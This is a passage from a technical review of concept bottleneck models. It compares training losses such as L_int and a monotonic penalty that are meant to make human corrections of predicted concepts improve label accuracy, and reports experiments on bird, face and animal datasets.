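The proof assumes that f can represent the true probabilities exactly and that f receives the true concepts plus a separate residual after a correction. It also applies to the whole population of photographs, not a finite training set. The experiments use a linear f, which can usually only approximate those probabilities.

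Localisation has no such proof, and mutual information between large vectors is too hard to estimate to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga relies instead on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find the simpler of several solutions that fit equally well. When L_int supplies the true beak shape in a fixed place, f can read it there, and the residual has to learn only leg colour. In the alternative solution, the encoder has to predict beak shape in its own unit, encode it again in the residual, and still learn leg colour. He expects training to find the first solution, but this is a hypothesis.

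He offers some evidence for it from a network trained without concept loss. He picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer and set them to the true values of 22 CUB concepts whenever the program computed L_int. After training, correcting those units raised accuracy. The units had also come to predict their concepts, with a mean AUC of 80.8% (chance is 50%). This is probably because L_int fits the weights of f to true concept values in those 22 units, and the ordinary label loss uses the same f, so the encoder lowers that loss most by producing similar values there. The AUC shows that the units contain concept information, but the rest of the network may contain it too.

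### How close RandInt comes to the same objective

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that RandInt implicitly minimises L_int because it also trains the model to predict the label from true concept values. He describes RandInt as approximating L_int in expectation, which can't be meant literally for more than a few concepts. With 22 concepts and a replacement probability of 0.25, RandInt corrects every concept at once in about one draw in 18 trillion.

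The two objectives are similar in the looser sense that both lower the label loss on inputs that contain true concept values. In CEMs, they can partly replace each other. For example, on the 22-concept version of CUB, a CEM trained without RandInt hardly responds to corrections, but adding L_int makes it respond.

RandInt and L_int have different effects in hybrid CBMs. RandInt did not make the hybrid models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues competitive once corrections began, while L_int makes large hybrid models respond strongly to corrections. One possible reason is that L_int puts more weight on true values. With λ_int = 5, the label loss on the fully corrected state counts five times as much as the ordinary label loss.

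### What L_int does to hybrid models

Espinosa Zarlenga's main tests use the 22-concept version of CUB and a linear f. He tried λ_int values of 0, 1, 5 and 10 and kept the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data. The chosen value was 5 for hybrid CBMs and CEMs, and 10 for most other designs.

A hybrid CBM with 500 free units barely responded to corrections when trained without L_int. Adding L_int made its accuracy rise steeply with corrections, and after several it exceeded that of an independent CBM with every concept corrected. The independent model predicted from the concepts alone, so the hybrid was probably combining the corrections with information from its residual. The hybrid still predicted the concepts about as well, with a mean AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%.

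To check which inputs f relied on, he also listed the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five matched those of the independent CBM, although 500 of the hybrid's 522 inputs were free units. Two independent CBMs trained from different starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

This is good evidence that L_int makes f use the concepts, but it does not show that the residual has little effect. The free units can take values of any size, while the concept values lie between 0 and 1, so even small residual weights can have a large effect. Relatedly, Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information about the label from the residual.

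They measure that dependence by replacing the residual with something that does not depend on the input and counting how often the predicted label stays the same. Their training penalty discourages differences between the predictions with and without the residual. On CelebA and a digit-addition task, the penalty reduced the use of the residual and strengthened the response to corrections, but it could reduce accuracy where good predictions required the extra information. L_int has no such penalty, so it does not limit how much f uses the residual, provided f predicts well with the true concepts.

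*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler remedy, which is to switch off the whole residual pathway at random during training. On CelebA, Debot and Marra found that this reduced dependence on the residual less than their own penalty did.

L_int also depends on the model having somewhere to store extra information that corrections do not erase. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of animal photographs, using only 9 of its 85 attributes as concepts. Even with L_int, a jointly trained CBM without a residual lost accuracy at first as corrections overwrote its leaked information.

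### Updating the residual after a correction

A correction doesn't change the free units of a hybrid CBM, so they may conflict with the corrected value. L_int trains f on such conflicts, but only when every concept is corrected. Partly for this reason, sufficiency and localisation don't rule out harm, as *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) let the correction change the residual as well. Their model, the Res-SCBM, extends the stochastic CBM by adding residual logits to the joint normal distribution of the concept logits. For each photograph, the encoder predicts a mean for every logit and one covariance matrix for all of them.

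When a person corrects a concept, the means of the residual logits change by the same formula that a PSCBM uses to revise its other concepts. Suppose the model gives "hooked beak" a mean logit of −1 and one residual unit a mean logit of 1. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is −0.5, so the unit tends to be on when the beak looks straight. A person confirms that the beak is hooked, and the program raises the concept's logit to 3. The residual unit's mean logit changes by −0.5 × 4 = −2, to −1. The unit's probability of being on, calculated at its mean logit, falls from 73% to 27%.

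For L_int, the program carries out this update with every concept corrected.

1. It sets the concepts to their true values c and converts these to logits with the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues.
2. It updates the mean of the residual logits by the same formula, and reduces their covariance to reflect what the concepts have revealed.
3. It samples new residual values, each 0 or 1, from the updated distribution.
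4. The label predictor f receives c and the new residuals, and the label loss scores its prediction.

L_int can therefore train both how a correction changes the residual and how f combines the two. Marcou and colleagues add L_int to the usual stochastic CBM loss with a weight of 1.

### Twenty residual variables against 500

Marcou and colleagues then tested whether L_int keeps corrections useful when the residual pathway is large. On the 22-concept version of CUB, they trained models with 20 and with 500 residual variables, each with and without L_int, using three random seeds. A program corrected the concepts in random order.

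| Residual variables | Without L_int | With L_int |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accuracy rises with corrections | Accuracy rises more strongly |
| 500 | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy rises strongly, much as with 20 |

With L_int and 20 residual variables, accuracy passed 90% once every concept was corrected. A linear classifier that received only the 22 true concept values reached 84.9%. Since f is also linear, it must have got the difference from the residual. The model can therefore use the corrections and the extra information together, which is what Espinosa Zarlenga's account of benign leakage predicts. (Before any corrections, too, the Res-SCBM was far more accurate on this task than a stochastic CBM without a residual.)

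The smaller model responds to corrections without L_int probably because gradient descent can find a way of predicting the species without the concepts much more easily with 500 variables than with this model's 20. A lack of space for the label isn't the whole explanation, since eight yes-or-no variables are enough to give each of 200 species its own code.

All four versions predicted the concepts about equally well, both before corrections and as they accumulated. This rules out two explanations for why the large model without L_int responded poorly: that it predicted the concepts badly, and that correcting one concept made its estimates of the others worse. The difference must come from what the residual contains, how it changes after a correction, or how f weighs it against the concepts. Checking a model's concept predictions therefore would not show whether its label responds to corrections.

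The test provides less evidence about how much updating the residual helps. All four versions update it, so the update alone was not enough to keep the large model responsive. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM, whose 500 free units stay fixed during corrections, became responsive with L_int alone, though it used a higher weight of 5. Marcou and colleagues did not report a version with L_int and a fixed residual, which would show how much the update adds.

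They also note that the update may sometimes do very little. It uses only the covariance between a concept and a residual variable within a single photograph. If that covariance is close to zero, correcting the concept leaves the residual almost unchanged, even if the two rise and fall together across photographs because the encoder predicts similar means for them. The covariance also becomes harder to learn as the residual grows. With 22 concepts and 20 residual variables, the covariance matrix has 903 distinct entries per photograph, and with 500 residual variables it has 136,503.

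## Penalising single corrections that raise the error

L_int trains a model on a single corrected state, in which every labelled concept has its true value. But a model may have hundreds of concepts, and few people checking a photograph will verify more than a handful. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Gregory Verghese and colleagues, studies partly corrected states. It measures how often correcting a few concepts raises a model's error, and it proposes a training loss that penalises each correction that does.

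### Endpoint harm and partial harm

For a set S of corrected concepts, let R(S) be the average label loss when the concepts in S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predictions, and the residual stays as it was. The harm of correcting S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set, meaning that nobody has corrected anything. If η(S) is positive, the corrections made the model worse on average. Verghese and colleagues call this endpoint harm when S contains every labelled concept and partial harm when it contains only some of them.

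Both are net figures. If correcting the beak lowers the loss by 0.5 on one photograph and raises it by 0.1 on another, the average harm over the two is −0.2, even though the second answer got worse.

A model can have a lot of partial harm without any endpoint harm. In the earlier example of paired errors, L_int is zero because correcting both concepts always gives the right label, yet correcting only one lowers accuracy. L_int doesn't measure this drop because it is never computed on a state with one correction. With 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible states, and the ordinary label loss and L_int together cover two of them.

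### Harmful corrections despite nearly benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it satisfies sufficiency and localisation. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that meeting these conditions does not rule out harm. For any small ε and any large M, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, the two sides of the sufficiency condition differ by less than ε, and correcting a concept raises the average squared error by more than M.

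Their proof constructs such a case from coin flips. The labelled concept C and an unlabelled factor U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The label is a number, Y = C + b · U, with b greater than 1. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p and outputs Ĉ. The residual doesn't store U itself. It stores whether U differs from the *predicted* concept:

Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can recover U as Ĉ ⊕ Z, so it computes

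f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + b · (Ĉ ⊕ Z).

Take b = 10 and p = 0.01, so the possible labels are 0, 1, 10 and 11. Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the true label is 1, but the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for the concept.

| | Concept value | Z | U as recovered by f | Predicted label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

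The concept is now right, but Z still refers to its old value, so f recovers the wrong U. The same happens in all of the 1% of cases where the encoder has made a mistake. In the other 99%, the correction changes nothing and the error is zero. The average squared error therefore rises from 0.01 to 1, a harm of 0.99.

Both conditions for benign leakage seem to be met. The true concept provides 1 bit of information about the label, and the predicted concept also provides 1 bit once Z is known, so localisation holds exactly. The photograph provides 1 bit beyond C, namely U. The residual provides 0.92 of that bit, because C and Z together give the right U 99% of the time. With p = 0.001 and b = 100, the residual provides 0.99 bits and the harm is about 10.

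The harm can grow without limit because b stretches the label without changing any of the information measures. The share of exactly right predictions is 99% both before and after the correction, and only the size of the errors grows. If the four labels were classes, a loss that accounts for confidence would still reflect the damage. The f that best fits the uncorrected inputs assigns probability 1 to one value of U. After a correction that changes the concept, it assigns probability 1 to the wrong value, so the negative log-likelihood is infinite.

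Retraining f alone would barely help. Once the true value overwrites Ĉ, C and Z determine U with only 99% certainty, so no f can bring the average squared error below b² · p · (1 − p) = 0.99. The residual Z has to change. If Z stored U directly, correcting the concept would remove the error, and training on L_int would push the encoder to learn this because the loss on corrected inputs would fall to zero. Flipping Z whenever a correction flips the concept would also work. The proof rules out this second fix by holding the residual fixed, whereas Marcou and colleagues designed the Res-SCBM to update it.

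The theorem therefore concerns the two conditions and does not show that L_int fails. Its example has only one labelled concept, so the harm is endpoint harm. Verghese and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the same mechanism can operate at any single correction in a longer sequence, but the evidence that L_int leaves partial harm comes from their experiments. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations alone can make a model respond well to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The new part of the theorem is that the harm has no upper limit, even when f is close to the best possible predictor for uncorrected inputs.

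### The monotonic loss

If correcting one more concept never raised the average loss, whatever the person had already corrected, then no set of corrections could do harm. Verghese and colleagues turn this requirement into a penalty. Write ℓ(S) for the label loss on one photograph with the concepts in S corrected, and let i be the next concept. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S with i added) − ℓ(S)) ]

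where E averages over the photographs and over randomly drawn pairs of S and i. A correction that lowers the loss from 0.9 to 0.7 adds nothing to the penalty, and one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.2.

This is stricter than requiring that corrections do no harm on average. For the two photographs above, where correcting the beak changed the loss by −0.5 and +0.1, the harm is −0.2 but the penalty is 0.05, because the improvement on one photograph doesn't offset the damage on the other. The penalty also compares the loss after each correction with the loss just before it, rather than with the uncorrected model's loss. If two corrections take the loss from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, the second is penalised, although the loss is still lower than at the start.

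With k concepts there are k · 2^(k−1) possible steps, which is 80 for five concepts and about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for 50. The program therefore samples only a few for each training batch, five in the main experiments.

1. It draws the number of concepts already corrected, with every number from 0 to k − 1 equally likely.
2. It puts the concepts in random order. The ones at the front, up to the number drawn, form S, and the next one is i.
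3. It runs f on both states for every example in the batch and averages the increases in loss, counting decreases as zero.

The first correction is therefore as likely to be sampled as the last, unlike in RandInt. First corrections are still a small part of training. On CUB with 50 concepts and batches of 512 photographs, one pass through the data contains 75 sampled steps, of which an average of 1.5 start from the uncorrected state.

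Verghese and colleagues block the gradient of L_mono at the concept predictions. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by changing its concept predictions, even if this made them less accurate. In their synthetic experiments, concept error rose significantly without the block. The gradient still reaches the residual and the label predictor, so they can learn to interpret true concept values consistently.

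The block leaves two ways to reduce the penalty. The model can lower the loss after the correction, or it can raise the loss before it, since ℓ(S) enters with a minus sign. The other parts of the training loss work against the second way:

L = (L_label + λ_concept · L_concept + λ_int · L_int + λ_mono · L_mono) / (1 + λ_concept + λ_int + λ_mono)

where L_label is the ordinary label loss without corrections. L_int is also needed because a model that ignores its concepts entirely has an L_mono of zero.

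IntCEM (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) evaluates the label prediction only at the start and end of a sequence of corrections that a learned policy chooses. L_mono compares the states before and after a single correction, needs no policy, and does not affect the concept predictions.

In the example with paired errors, L_mono is zero only if f ignores concept 2. When the label loss and L_int have equal weight, the best such f gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that concept 1 indicates. Correcting concept 1 then raises accuracy from 80% to 100%, and correcting concept 2 changes nothing. Without the penalty, f could use the paired errors and was right 100% of the time before any correction, so corrections do less harm partly because accuracy starts lower.

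### Five known concepts, with every order checked

Verghese and colleagues first tested the losses on artificial data with few enough concepts to evaluate every possible state. Each example has five labelled concepts and 2, 5, 10 or 15 unlabelled ones, all drawn from a normal distribution. The input consists of 64 noisy mixtures of the concepts. A weighted sum of the concepts, plus noise, determines a yes-or-no label. A parameter ω between 0.1 and 0.9 multiplies the weights of the unlabelled concepts, and 1 − ω multiplies those of the labelled ones, so a higher ω makes the labelled set less complete.

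The model was a hybrid CBM with five residual units and only linear parts. The researchers trained 10,500 versions with different loss weights, different correlations between concepts, and five random seeds. They evaluated each version in all 32 states and for all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five concepts.

Without either loss, both endpoint and partial harm were positive, and 84% of the orders were harmful. Adding L_int made endpoint harm negative, so full correction helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono as well cut the maximum partial harm (the harm in a model's worst partly corrected state) by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did.

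A regression across all the models also links each loss weight to a different kind of harm. An increase of one standard deviation in log λ_int was associated with a fall of 0.38 standard deviations in endpoint harm, and the same increase in log λ_mono was associated with a fall of 0.34 standard deviations in maximum partial harm. The pattern held whether or not the known and unknown concepts were correlated.

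In a test that sampled up to 40 steps per batch, increasing the number of samples helped up to about five and very little beyond that. The test also used five known concepts, which give 80 possible steps, so five samples cover at most 5 of the 80 in each batch. The researchers kept five samples per batch for CUB, which has vastly more possible steps, and did not report a similar test there.

### Fifty concepts on CUB

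For CUB, Verghese and colleagues used each photograph's original attribute labels, not the 112 concepts cleaned by majority vote. A "true" value therefore describes the individual bird rather than its species, but it can also contain a crowdworker's mistake. CLIP, a frozen, pretrained image network, turned each photograph into 512 numbers. A hybrid CBM computed 50 concepts and 32 residual values from these numbers, and a linear f predicted the species.

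The researchers built 80 different sets of 50 attributes that varied in how much information they give about the species. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the true values of each set and divided its loss on validation data by that of a classifier that uses only how common each species is. The score would be 0 if the concepts fully determined the species and 1 if they didn't help predict it. The 80 sets scored between 0.60 and 0.86, so even the most complete one left most of the uncertainty about the species. The study therefore provides little evidence about models whose concepts nearly determine the label.

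For each set they trained three models from the same initial weights: one without either loss, one with L_int at a weight of 1, and one that added L_mono at a weight of 100. A program then corrected the test photographs' concepts in the same 512 random orders for all three models. These orders almost certainly include all 50 possible first corrections, but only about a third of the 1,225 possible first pairs.

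Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198 nat. With L_int, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019 nat. However, in 91.2% of the correction orders, the label loss of the model with L_int was higher at some intermediate point than before any correction. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 nat.

Adding L_mono reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and cut the maximum partial harm by about 93%, to 0.0004 nat. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at 37.5 to 42.2 percentage points for the fall in harmful orders and 0.0047 to 0.0053 nat for the fall in maximum partial harm. Accuracy without corrections hardly changed. Lai and colleagues found similar reductions on 80 concept sets that they generated themselves, but they dispute that lower harm means better corrections.

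The percentages make the harm seem more serious than the amounts do. An order counts as harmful if the loss exceeds its starting value by more than 10⁻⁸ nat at any of 49 intermediate points. On a finite test set, a group of corrections with no true effect will appear to raise the loss slightly about half the time, so some of the remaining 51.4% could be noise. The largest harm among some 25,000 sampled states is 0.0054 nat, which lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right species by about half a per cent of its value.

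The benefits of corrections are just as small. With L_int, supplying all 50 true values would lower the loss by only 0.0019 nat on average. CLIP's features and the residual probably identify most of the birds well enough that noisy attribute labels add little. L_mono therefore removes small amounts of harm from models that had little to gain from corrections. Its effect could be quite different in a model that depends heavily on its concepts.

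### Why less complete concept sets go with more harm

In both studies, corrections did more harm when the labelled concepts left more of the label unexplained. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of harm changes when incompleteness (ω in the synthetic data, the classifier score on CUB) rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Synthetic data | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint harm | +0.37 | +0.13 |
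| Maximum partial harm | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Share of harmful orders | +0.24 | +0.19 |

In the synthetic data, the association between incompleteness and maximum partial harm is indistinguishable from zero. So with a less complete concept set, harm occurred along more of the correction orders, but the worst partly corrected state was no worse. The associations on CUB are modest, though Verghese and colleagues describe incompleteness as a strong predictor.

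They attribute the link to how f combines concepts with the residual. When important concepts are missing, f has to rely more on the residual, and it may learn to use the residual together with the encoder's predictions, including their mistakes. A correction then changes a prediction but not the residual, which gives f a combination that was rare or absent in training. The coin-flip example is an extreme case of this.

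A simpler reason may also contribute. Harm is a net figure, and a true value that carries little information about the label brings little benefit to offset any damage. In the synthetic data, raising ω from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the weights of the labelled concepts to a ninth of their size, so correcting them brings much less benefit. Reporting increases and decreases in loss separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

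### Corrections that contradict the remaining predictions

Unfamiliar combinations can also arise without a residual, when a person corrects one of several related concepts. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that grades how a brain tumour is responding to treatment by comparing successive scans. Some of its concepts are measurements, others are percentage changes in those measurements, and others indicate whether a change exceeds a threshold. When a program set randomly chosen concepts to their true values, the model's classification score fell below its uncorrected level once more than two concepts had been corrected. *TRACE* attributes this to contradictions, such as a corrected measurement alongside a percentage change that no longer matches it.

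Leakage may also explain why corrections raise the error. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of a standard CBM, and attributed this to irrelevant information in the concept representations. The two causes need different remedies, because removing leaked information would not stop a corrected measurement from contradicting a predicted percentage, whereas correcting related concepts together would.

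Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their half-corrected states are implausible. Their program corrects attributes one at a time rather than in groups, so it can mix true and predicted wing colours, as RandInt can. Some of the partial harm on CUB may come from such combinations, and some of the training with L_mono prepares the model for them. The researchers suggest sampling plausible states more often.

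They name two further limits of random sampling. First, a policy or the person's own judgement would choose the concepts in use, and a model trained on random orders may behave differently on the orders those choices produce. Second, giving every order the same probability may miss important regions among the 10¹⁵ states, which might include small sets of especially informative concepts that a good policy would ask about early. With 50 concepts, a given pair is the starting set for a sampled step only about once in 61,000 draws, and the longest training run, of 300 passes, contains only 22,500 draws.

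## Accuracy when nobody corrects the model

People using a concept bottleneck model will leave many of its predictions uncorrected. Training on simulated corrections could make those predictions worse, because f then learns partly from true concept values, which it never receives when nobody corrects the model.

The table compares each method with a matched baseline from the same study. Each arrow points from the baseline to the model with the added training. The figures come from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues for IntCEM, Hoffmann and colleagues for the PSCBM, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* for the hybrid CBMs, and Marcou and colleagues for the Res-SCBM. Higher is better for AUC and concept accuracy, and lower is better for squared error.

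| Added training, data | Baseline | Label accuracy | Concept quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM, CUB, 112 concepts | CEM with RandInt | 79.00% → 78.03% | AUC 94.46% → 92.51% |
| IntCEM, CUB, 22 concepts | CEM with RandInt | 75.52% → 74.70% | AUC 94.65% → 94.42% |
| IntCEM, CelebA | CEM with RandInt | 31.04% → 38.09% | AUC 85.28% → 88.25% |
| Simulated corrections, CUB, 112 concepts | PSCBM | 68.40% → 68.20% | Accuracy 94.93% → 94.90% |
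| L_int, CUB, 50 concepts | Hybrid CBM | 77.94% → 78.21% | Squared error 0.1410 → 0.1558 |
| L_int and L_mono, CUB, 50 concepts | Hybrid CBM | 77.94% → 78.11% | Squared error 0.1410 → 0.1461 |
| L_int, CUB, 112 concepts | Res-SCBM | 70.87% → 71.80% | AUC 97.97% → 97.97% |
| L_int, CUB, 22 concepts | Res-SCBM | 64.43% → 68.20% | AUC 97.33% → 97.53% |
| L_int, AwA2, 9 concepts | Res-SCBM | 91.87% → 91.77% | AUC 99.10% → 99.10% |

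Only rows from the same study are comparable. A CEM trained with RandInt on the 112 concepts of CUB scored 79.00% in the IntCEM study but 70.50% in tests by Marcou and colleagues, who used a smaller image encoder and smaller photographs. This 8.5-point difference is larger than any change in the table.

The IntCEM rows also use a baseline, RandInt, that already trains on simulated corrections. They therefore show the accuracy lost by moving from RandInt to IntCEM and don't include the slight loss from RandInt itself.

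### IntCEM and the weight of its policy

How much accuracy IntCEM loses depends on λ_roll, the weight of the loss that trains its policy to imitate Skyline. The next table shows the results for the three values of λ_roll that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| Data and measure | CEM | λ_roll = 0.1 | λ_roll = 1 | λ_roll = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts: label accuracy | 79.00% | 77.79% | 78.03% | 76.20% |
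| CUB, 112 concepts: concept AUC | 94.46% | 93.39% | 92.51% | 89.63% |
| CUB, 22 concepts: label accuracy | 75.52% | 74.66% | 74.70% | 70.39% |
| CUB, 22 concepts: concept AUC | 94.65% | 94.50% | 94.42% | 92.70% |
| CelebA: label accuracy | 31.04% | 30.66% | 32.89% | 38.09% |
| CelebA: concept AUC | 85.28% | 85.35% | 86.46% | 88.25% |

On CUB, the best IntCEM is about a point less accurate than the CEM with either concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention a small drop on CUB but say IntCEM is at least as accurate as the other models on most tasks. With 112 concepts, the drop is less than twice the standard deviation between runs (about 0.6 for each model), so its exact size is uncertain after only five runs. With 22 concepts, the drop is more than twice the larger of the two models' standard deviations.

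Raising the weight to 5 hurts both label accuracy and concept AUC on CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a high weight encourages the model to rely more on corrections, which lets it make more mistakes without them. But the same should happen on CelebA, where both measures improve. At a weight of 0.1, IntCEM performs almost the same as the CEM on CelebA, so the long sequences and the heavier penalty don't improve performance there by themselves.

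A better explanation for CelebA may be that the rollout loss acts as extra supervision. The model can predict Skyline's choice only if the concept vectors carry information about which concepts the encoder has wrong and which label is right. The CelebA task has about 10,800 training photographs for 256 classes of very unequal size, and only six concept labels per photograph, so extra supervision could help a good deal. In the 2022 experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a CEM trained on the six concepts was about 5 points more accurate on this task than an ordinary network trained without them. Each CUB photograph already has many more concept labels, so there the rollout loss may mainly interfere with the concept loss, since both train the same encoder. This explanation can't be complete, because the version of CUB with fewer concept labels lost more label accuracy at the highest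 weight.

The experimenters chose the weight by the area under the intervention curve, so the chosen model may not be the best one for someone who never makes corrections. This made almost no difference to label accuracy. The chosen weights, 5 on CelebA and 1 elsewhere, also gave the best label accuracy without corrections on every task except the incomplete digit task, where a weight of 0.1 was 0.2 points better. The choice did affect concept quality. On the full CUB set, a weight of 0.1 would have raised concept AUC by 0.88 points and lowered label accuracy by 0.24 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

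Whether a loss of one point is worth accepting depends on how often corrections arrive. With a random quarter of the concept groups corrected, IntCEM was 4.4 points ahead of the CEM on the full CUB set. If people correct that many groups on a share q of the photographs and none on the rest, the two models are equally accurate overall when

4.4 · q = 0.97 · (1 − q),

which gives q of about 18%. On the 22-concept version, where IntCEM's lead after a quarter of the corrections was only 0.5 points, q would have to be about 62%. The calculation assumes that people pick photographs at random. In practice they would probably look at doubtful ones first, where a correction can do more.

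### Why the cost is often small or even negative

In several of these experiments, the added training could do little to lower accuracy. When a PSCBM is trained on simulated corrections, everything except the covariance is frozen, so the training can affect uncorrected predictions only through the covariance. The loss of 0.2 points is about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

The hybrid CBMs also get their image features from a frozen network, CLIP, so no loss can make those features worse. IntCEM, by contrast, trains its whole image encoder on CUB, so an extra loss can change which details of a bird the encoder picks up.

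The differences between the hybrid CBMs are tiny anyway. The 0.27-point rise with L_int amounts to about six of the 2,374 test photographs. Adding L_mono then lowered accuracy by 0.10 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16). Verghese and colleagues calculated this interval from the differences across 80 concept sets, all tested on the same photographs, so it is good evidence about other concept sets but weaker evidence about other photographs. In their synthetic experiments, moderate weights on the two losses changed accuracy by at most 0.043 points, which is less than one example in a test set of 2,000.

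Adding a loss can't lower the minimum of the ordinary loss on the training photographs, because the same weights were available without it. So if the model becomes more accurate on new photographs, the added loss must have led gradient descent to weights that generalise better, or to good weights that it would otherwise have missed.

The Res-SCBM results fit this account. The CUB training set has about 24 photographs per species. With 22 concepts and no L_int, the model scored about the same as the ordinary network in the same study (64.43% against 64.77%), and L_int added almost four points. Marcou and colleagues found almost no difference on Animals with Attributes, which has about 450 training photographs per animal. The ordinary network reached 92.5% there, so there was probably little left to gain.

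L_int may also have helped simply by making label errors count roughly twice as much relative to concept errors, because with a weight of 1 it adds a second label loss as large as the first. Training a Res-SCBM with double the ordinary label loss and no L_int would test this. Marcou and colleagues trained each version only three times, but the gain of 3.8 points is about five times the standard deviation between runs.

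### When f learns only from true concepts

Independent training trains f only on true concept values. This can greatly reduce accuracy when nobody corrects the model, because f cannot learn which predicted concepts are unreliable.

Suppose two concepts are always both present or both absent, and the label is positive exactly when they are present, which is half the time. The encoder gets concept 1 right in 95% of cases and concept 2 in 70%, with independent errors, and outputs only zeros and ones. An f fitted to the true values receives two identical columns, so the training data provide no basis for weighting either concept more. If f weights them equally, it is right in the 66.5% of cases where both predictions are correct and, by guessing, in half of the 32% where they disagree, so its accuracy is 82.5%. An f fitted to the predictions learns to follow concept 1 and gets 95% right. RandInt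 and L_int both still train f partly on predictions, so it can learn how reliable each concept's predictions are.

In tests on CUB by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the independent CBM identified the species correctly 60.25% of the time, compared with 78.16% for the joint CBM with logits. Training f on true concept values may not explain this gap, because the sequential CBM, whose f learned from predicted values, did even worse, at 53.41%. The independent and sequential CBMs predicted concepts equally well, with an AUC of 89.85%. One possible reason the sequential CBM did worse is that an encoder predicts concepts more accurately on its training photographs than on new ones, so f learns to rely on details that don't recur.

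The 18-point gap must therefore come largely from other differences. The joint encoder is trained on the label loss as well as the concept loss, and it predicted the concepts better, with an AUC of 93.68%. Its label predictor f also takes logits as input. When f takes probabilities instead, the gap is about 15 points.

On the 22-concept version of CUB, the independent CBM was almost 24 points behind the joint CBM with logits in label accuracy, despite having the higher concept AUC (93.65% against 92.87%). Better concept predictions therefore cannot explain the gap. The joint model's accuracy varied widely between runs, but the gap is about three times its standard deviation of 7.9 points. Leakage in the joint model remains the most likely cause of the gap.

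The other tasks show no such penalty. On CelebA, the independent, sequential and joint CBMs all scored between 23.9% and 24.5%. On the digit-addition task, the independent CBM had a label AUC of 87.66%, higher than both joint versions (86.09% with logits and 79.25% with probabilities), although the joint models predicted the digits better. The digits fully determine the label, and f had two hidden layers, so it could learn to add the digits from their true values, without noise from the encoder.

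### What accuracy leaves out

Label accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the concepts that a person reads. L_int raised the label accuracy of the hybrid CBMs slightly but increased their squared concept error by about 10%. The typical (root mean square) distance between a predicted probability and the attribute's label grew from 0.375 to 0.395. Adding L_mono removed about two thirds of that increase. Concept error was therefore still slightly higher with both losses than with neither, although Verghese and colleagues report that their combined training preserves concept performance.

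Their models suggest one possible cause, which is that L_int encourages f to give the concepts more weight, though it has no direct effect on the concept predictions. The ordinary label loss then affects those predictions more strongly, and can move them away from the true attributes if that helps to identify the species. L_mono may reduce this effect by making f less sensitive to the difference between a predicted and a true value. The researchers also kept the version of each model with the lowest validation value of its own training loss, so the three kinds of model may have stopped at different stages of training. This could account for some of the difference.

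Measures of concept quality can also miss problems. AUC depends only on how a concept's probabilities rank the photographs. If a model halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but the probability of a hooked beak could drop from 0.9 to 0.45, and a person would conclude that the beak isn't hooked. Averages over all concepts also hide which ones got worse. Mean AUC could drop a little because every concept got slightly worse, or because a few concepts that distinguish similar species got much worse.

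Unlike the negative log-likelihood, accuracy doesn't depend on how confident the model is. On CelebA, where some classes are much more common than others, accuracy mostly reflects performance on the common ones. Two models with the same accuracy can also be correct on different photographs.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the answer came from the concepts. The Res-SCBM of Marcou and colleagues had only nine concepts for 50 animals, yet it was right 91.77% of the time before any correction. A stochastic CBM without a residual pathway reached 68.43%, and a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached 76.20%. Much of the Res-SCBM's accuracy must therefore come from its residual variables, which have no names. A person who confirms that all nine concepts are right still can't tell from them why the model chose one animal over another with the same nine values.

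## Telling better use of corrections from a weaker response or a worse start

L_mono lowers the measured harm of corrections, but this does not necessarily mean that the corrected answers are better. Lai and colleagues point out two other ways for harm to fall. A model that barely responds to corrections is harmed little by them, but also benefits little. A model can also start from worse predictions, which lowers harm because harm is measured from the model's own uncorrected loss. They propose a correction audit to tell these cases apart, and apply it to two training methods for breast ultrasound, to L_mono and to IntCEM.

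### Harm, useful gain and the starting loss

The audit averages the rises and falls in label loss separately. Harm, H, is the average rise over all corrections, with corrections that lower the loss counted as zero. Useful gain, G, is the average fall, with corrections that raise the loss counted as zero. For any model,

corrected loss = starting loss + H − G.

The harm described in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* is the net figure, H − G, for a given set of corrected concepts.

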